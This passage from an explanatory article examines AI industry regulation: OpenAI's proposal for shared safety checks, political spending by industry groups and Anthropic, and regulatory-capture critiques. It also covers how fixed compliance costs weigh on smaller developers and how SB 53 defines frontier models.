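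OpenAI made a similar appeal in early December, proposing that developers prove their safeguards work each time a model passes an agreed threshold, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). It said its own pauses had hurt its competitive position, and that a company that holds back alone can lose ground. It had also published a record of how well its models predict text, as a possible common measure of progress. Armstrong and his co-authors found that teams take more risks when they know more about each other's capabilities, so a public measure could make the race worse unless a binding rule comes with it.

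### Political spending and smaller rivals

Both sides pay to influence these rules. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes a patchwork of state AI laws, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments. Its backers include the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, in a personal capacity. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger AI safeguards. That is less than three hours of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, so the donation is much weaker evidence of commitment than a six-week delay would be.

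Critics call Anthropic's campaign regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, argues that the leading developers would write rules that only companies with large legal teams can satisfy, shutting others out. He also objects that Amodei worries about controlling AI but not about controlling the officials who could switch it off.

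A fixed safety cost takes a larger share of a small developer's revenue than of a large one's. If testing, audits and paperwork cost $20 million a year, Anthropic would pay 0.03% of its revenue, which is about $67 billion a year based on its third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion. A developer with sales of $50 million would pay 40%, and might never get started.

Amodei replies that such rules should exempt small companies. According to Lawfare, he has repeatedly asked lawmakers to reduce the burden on developers not at the frontier. California's SB 53 reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, for whom the same $20 million would be at most 4% of revenue. His November proposal covers only companies at or near the frontier. Its waiting period could even favour companies it doesn't cover, which could keep using their best models to build better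 ones while the leaders wait.

An exemption only partly answers the objection, because the start-up that matters most, the one about to catch up, would face the full cost just as it became a real competitor. By then, though, its model would be dangerous enough to need testing. Lawmakers also have trouble deciding which models to cover. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and according to Kaplan, most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer. A law that used only that test would miss many of the models it was written for.

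Anthropic's lobbying has given critics better evidence of regulatory capture than its essays have. Critics said that the leaked federal bill the company supported in October would override stricter state laws and make it very hard for the federal government to stop a dangerous model, according to iFeng's *Anthropic CEO长文硬刚！自曝雪藏Mythos 4个月，为AI安全自断财路* (2026). Six weeks later, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum that states can exceed, and that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. Both terms would raise Anthropic's costs, which counts against the charge of capture. But thezvi noted that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with SB 53 and another for its own decisions, and doubted that any large developer would find a required risk report hard to game.
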